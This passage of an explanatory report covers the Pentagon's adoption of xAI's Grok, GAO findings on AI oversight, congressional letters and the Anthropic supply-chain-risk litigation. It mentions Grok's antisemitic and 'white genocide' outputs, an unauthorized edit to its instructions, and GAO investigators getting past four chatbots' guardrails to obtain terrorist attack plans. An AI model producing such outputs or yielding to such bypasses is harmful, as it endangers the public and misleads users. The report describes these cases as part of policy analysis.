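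Johnson's memos deserve more weight than most of the other criticism because he was a named official whose division was responsible for testing models like Grok. But the memos are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether he was reporting new test results or reacting to the same scandals as everyone else. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, states that the memos received "little to no attention". It also leaves out the Journal's "in part", which makes Grok look like a bigger reason for his departure than the Journal reported.

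Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Journal on the record that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance right now" for a customer like the Defense Department, according to Wilkins. He was comparing their abilities in February 2026, and his comparison is weak evidence about safety.

There is also some evidence from civilian agencies. The New Republic wrote that several had shifted away from Grok, and Particle.news wrote that some kept it mainly for simulating adversaries in war games, where erratic answers do less harm. Most agencies had made little use of it. Reuters reviewed the government's 2025 inventories of AI use, which exclude the Pentagon, and found that only three of more than 400 entries naming a vendor involved xAI or Grok. In April 2026 xAI also lost a bid to build a product for the Department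 of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Grok had not met the department's requirements, but did not say which ones.

### Waivers and missing staff

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy made it easier to skip checks. The "SWAT team" he announced at Starbase can waive non-statutory requirements and take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. According to Lopez, the barriers he named included testing, authority to operate, contracting and data sharing. He also gave the CDAO 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics" for its leading projects, with progress reports at least monthly after that.

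Whether the team can waive a rule depends on where the rule comes from. Congress put the integrity standard for contractors into law, so the team cannot waive it for an ordinary contract. The Pentagon's rules on responsible AI are mostly memoranda and strategies, which the team can waive. There is no public evidence that it waived anything for Grok. But it may have an effect without issuing many waivers, because an official who wants another month of testing now has to expect a call from the team.

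The team belongs to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO, including its Responsible AI Division, reported directly to the deputy secretary for years, but since August 2025 it has reported to the same under secretary. The under secretary therefore supervises both the people who write and check the AI rules and the people who can set them aside.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the organizational change in *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026. GAO also noted that the January strategy, in line with Hegseth's speech, made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. Judging whether a model meets that criterion requires testing how it behaves.

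GAO found few people available for such an examination. A 2023 memo had authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. Of the 64 tasks the department listed in 2022 for putting its principles into practice, 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

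The department's Responsible AI Working Council, a forum where its branches were supposed to resolve such problems together, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The CDAO chose xAI during that gap. The council had no veto over purchases, so its meetings might not have changed the choice, but they would have given other parts of the department a place to raise objections. Officials said competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI, had kept the council from meeting. It has met again since, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets.

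GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

| Question about the chosen use of AI | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Had they set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to? | 9 had |
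| Had they taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 had |
| Would someone continuously monitor the system's outputs? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Had they identified operational risks? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Did any requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |

These figures do not cover Grok, because the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, before Grok was on the department's networks. GAO also warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported at least 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Two of the written answers bear more directly on Grok, a proprietary model in use on classified systems. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force complained that vendors revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models, Bot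 Mutiny reported.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the staffing problem. The department agreed to both in an email.

### What senators asked

Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth on February 9, before the Journal's article, in a letter released by Senator Ossoff's office (2026). They asked whether the department had reviewed Grok's antisemitic posts and fake pornography before the Starbase speech, and whether it had compared Grok thoroughly with other models. They also asked how it would protect service members' personal data, given Hegseth's promise to open the department's data to AI.

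The senators' best question was whether X or any other third party would have access to the department's prompts, outputs and logs. Prompts can be revealing even when the answers are worthless. An outsider who sees a series of questions about one country's bridges and fuel depots can tell where the military is looking. The senators also pointed out that SpaceX, which had just bought xAI, was itself a defense contractor, so it might learn things from the logs that would help it in other business with the Pentagon.

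Warren wrote on March 15 and could draw on the Journal's findings. She requested the classified-use agreement and the department's communications with Musk and xAI. She also asked whether the department had required fixes for the concerns the NSA, the GSA and Johnson had raised, what safeguards existed against leaks and data poisoning, and whether Grok had undergone any test and evaluation.

Her main evidence on leaks was that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up on Google in 2025. Google could find them because Grok's "share" button put them on public web pages. A closed military network has no such pages, so the incident is weak evidence about leaks there, though it does suggest that xAI had not thought hard about privacy when it designed the button. On a military network, the more likely leak is a user seeing an answer that draws on files they are not cleared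 to read, or a vendor's employee reading the logs.

The six senators had asked for a response by March 2, and Warren by March 30. It is unclear whether the department answered either letter. It had told DefenseScoop the year before that it replies to members of Congress directly, so an answer might never become public. Warren had also asked whether the department would use Grok in critical operational systems and, if so, what would keep it from contributing to targeting errors. In a court declaration in June, Stanley answered the first question but not the second.

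## Should a vendor's safety and conduct record count in a defense purchase?

The Pentagon went ahead with Grok despite warnings from the NSA, the GSA and its own chief of responsible AI. In September 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the most practical reason for buying it. According to Vincent, he told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because the leading model changes every month and the military could have been stuck with one that had fallen behind. Semafor's *Pentagon adds Musk’s Grok to its AI arsenal* (2026) had similarly argued in January that Hegseth, whatever he said about "woke" AI, was investing in all the leading models, as many organizations do.

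Having several suppliers also protects the military against outages and contract disputes, but that doesn't settle whether xAI should be one of them. By Stanley's count, the military would still have had two suitable models for its classified networks without Grok. A third supplier is still worth having, though it adds less protection than the second did.

Grok's strengths are a better reason to choose it. Michael says it is fast, and US officials found it effective at imitating an adversary in war games, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). A war-game planner wants a ruthless opponent, and a model that seldom refuses can play one well. The same compliance is a fault in intelligence analysis, so Grok's success in war games does little to justify using it for targeting.

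xAI's own defense is that government customers get a separate platform. Court papers about Anthropic's Claude give an idea of how much that can matter. The military uses a version called Claude Gov, and Anthropic cannot see its prompts or alter a model once it is on a defense network, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new one first. If the Pentagon runs Grok this way, nobody at xAI could repeat the overnight change of July 2025 inside Maven. But xAI would still train the next version, and the Pentagon would have to catch any new faults with its own tests.

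Grok's defenders gained another argument in November 2026, when GAO reported that its investigators had got past the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). A buyer who rejected every model that failed would have none of the four left. However, Grok could still be easier to manipulate than the others, because the fact that all four failed doesn't show how much effort each failure took. Guardrails against malicious users also matter less on a network where every user has a clearance, and wrong answers to honest questions are a greater worry there.

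### What xAI's record is evidence of

The argument for counting a vendor's record is that nobody can fully inspect a large language model. A buyer can test it only on a sample of the questions users will ask, and for the rest must rely partly on how carefully the developer works. Grok's public failures, from the unauthorized edit of May 2025 to the image scandal of the following winter, are evidence about how carefully xAI works.

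The Pentagon's CDAO declined to pursue Grok under the Biden administration partly because xAI made it hard to trace the sources of its training data and did too little red teaming, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal in February 2026. They also cited weak guardrails and a failure to follow federal standards for responsible AI. Later scandals may have influenced what they mentioned, but these are specific complaints about how the company worked, and xAI could have answered them with documents.

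A record also goes out of date. xAI has released newer models and now belongs to SpaceX, an experienced defense contractor. The department should probably respond to a bad record by requiring more testing and tighter control over changes, and exclude a vendor only as a last resort. Those conditions would have been a modest demand in this case, but the department has not publicly disclosed any for Grok.

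Public Citizen bases its objection on the administration's own rules. On July 23, 2025, nine days after xAI's award, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

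Public Citizen sent the White House budget office three letters about Grok. In February 2026, more than 30 organizations signed the third, which urged the government to bar Grok from federal systems. J.B. Branch, who works on tech accountability at Public Citizen, made the case against Grok in Lawfare that month. When the Journal reported the officials' warnings, he said that "political favoritism for Elon Musk" could not replace independent testing.

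The objection is strong on truthfulness, because a chatbot that brings up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions is not answering them truthfully. It is weaker on neutrality. That part of the order depends on the developer's intent, and xAI said it had intended neither that episode nor the praise of Hitler. Musk's marketing of Grok as an alternative to "woke AI" suggests that he wanted a slant, but doesn't prove that xAI trained one into the model. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, so it may not bind the Pentagon on the classified networks. Hegseth adopted a similar standard, "objectively truthful" AI, in January 2026, but there is no public sign that the department tested Grok against it.

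Gregory Allen's doubt that Grok and Claude were peers is separate from the question of xAI's conduct, and would apply even if that conduct had been perfect. His comparison may be out of date, but Michael's later praise of Grok's speed does not resolve that doubt, because Allen was talking about all the capabilities that matter to the military.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon did count Anthropic's conduct against it. In the fall of 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and xAI accepted that language.

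Hegseth argued that no vendor should hold a veto over the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the government in court and developed the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a good democratic argument for this view, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not the head of a software company.

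Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the department makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The warning about reliability resembles a manufacturer's safety rating, which a military buyer would normally welcome. But Anthropic wanted a binding limit, and a rating only informs the buyer. Michael said that at a December meeting the company proposed that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions. If so, the Pentagon's objection is understandable.

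The appeal to law has its own weakness, because the Pentagon writes some of the relevant limits itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this does not mean manual human control. The deputy secretary can waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need. The law of war would still apply, but a vendor that accepts "any lawful use" also accepts any later changes to the department's own policy.

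On February 24, the day after Axios reported xAI's agreement, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept the term. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

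### One designation, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The laws have similar purposes but define the danger differently.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Final, catch-all verb | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
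| Result | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a prior hearing, and had misused section 3252. She read that law as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also doubted the government's sincerity. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although the department's regulations assign that job to its under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. Thayer replied that she had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty.

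The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from the words "any person" and "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, reports that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as arranging or controlling something skillfully, and "deny" as declining to grant something. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product to deny its function, even if its motives are good.

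He then applied this to the facts in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over an overseas military operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On free speech, the majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's advocacy.

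Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to cover only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She relied on the law's history and on Congress's placement of "manipulate" at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Under the majority's reading, she argued, the next vendor would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being officially labeled a security threat.

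The text offers some support for each side. "Maliciously" qualifies only one verb in the list, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the others. But if "manipulate" is as neutral as the majority held, it could cover almost any limit that a software company builds into its product, and the more specific verbs before it would be nearly redundant.

The two courts also viewed the same incidents differently. One refusal the government cited occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix this, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed military operation. These facts make the Pentagon's fear of a sudden refusal seem weakly supported. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to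 the department's judgment of the risk, as courts often do in national security cases.

The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The 2018 law is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has reversed several panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

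### Which conduct the Pentagon counted

According to Lin, the government conceded in its case against Anthropic that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company to protect its models' integrity. xAI's critics make a similar argument. If every model is a black box, a buyer has to judge the people who make it, and their past conduct is some of the best evidence available.

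The majority's reading of the 2018 law would also cover xAI. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product operates, whatever the motive. An employee who rewrites a chatbot's instructions without permission, as xAI said happened in May 2025, seems to fit that description at least as well as a company that publishes its restrictions. The law permits but does not require the secretary to exclude a vendor, so the department broke no rule by treating the two companies differently.

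The Pentagon could defend treating Anthropic and xAI differently. Anthropic's restrictions applied to military work, while Grok's scandals happened on a public website. A model that refuses a task during an operation could lead to deaths, and xAI had promised not to block any lawful task. But the NSA's and GSA's concerns went beyond the public website, and deaths can also result when a model complies too readily.

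The contrast suggests that the Pentagon cares more about whether a vendor will let it decide how to use a model than about how well the vendor controls its own product. Two companies are a small sample, though, and the department may have pressed xAI in private. OpenAI's case also complicates this reading, because the company got a classified agreement after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in February that he was seeking one with the same limits as Anthropic's. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in the deal as "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the business. A vendor that accepts the Pentagon's term may still be able to keep some safeguards, as long as it does not claim the final say.

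### What Congress has tried

In August 2025, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, proposed that the 2026 defense act bar the Pentagon from signing contracts with xAI and cancel any that existed (Ocasio-Cortez, 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*). Trump signed the act without the ban on December 18, and four days later the Pentagon announced its agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil.

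Congress has banned companies by name before, including the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE in the 2019 act, but banning an American AI developer would have been a much bigger step. The amendment also might not have covered the Pentagon's purchases of Grok, because it named only X.AI Corp. The July 2025 award seems to have gone through AIQ Phase LLC, and SpaceX now supplies Grok under the Starshield name.

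Congress did enact a provision that applies to every vendor. Section 1533 of the 2026 act orders the Pentagon to set up a team, led by the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance, testing, security, documentation of how a model was developed, and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for buying future models. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum scores and left important terms undefined, so the department will largely decide how demanding the framework is.

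The timetable is slow. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then Grok will have been on GenAI.mil for 16 months and in Maven for at least 18. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful tool used by a few targeting specialists could fall outside the requirement. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its purchasing within 120 days so that it could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The faster purchasing process was therefore due about eight months before the assessment framework.

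Another provision, section 1513, is more relevant to the concerns about xAI. It requires security standards for AI contractors that cover insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and it requires the department to weigh those dangers against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth's January strategy suggests he would favor speed, since it says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

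In July 2026 the House and Senate had drafts of the 2027 defense act, with provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and on competition in AI purchasing. Incident reports could give future buyers a record of how each model behaves in military use, which would be better evidence than its behavior on X. Both drafts also covered autonomous weapons, and the Senate's specified in much more detail what the Pentagon's policy must contain. If Congress adopts something like the Senate's draft, part of what Anthropic tried to secure by contract would become law.
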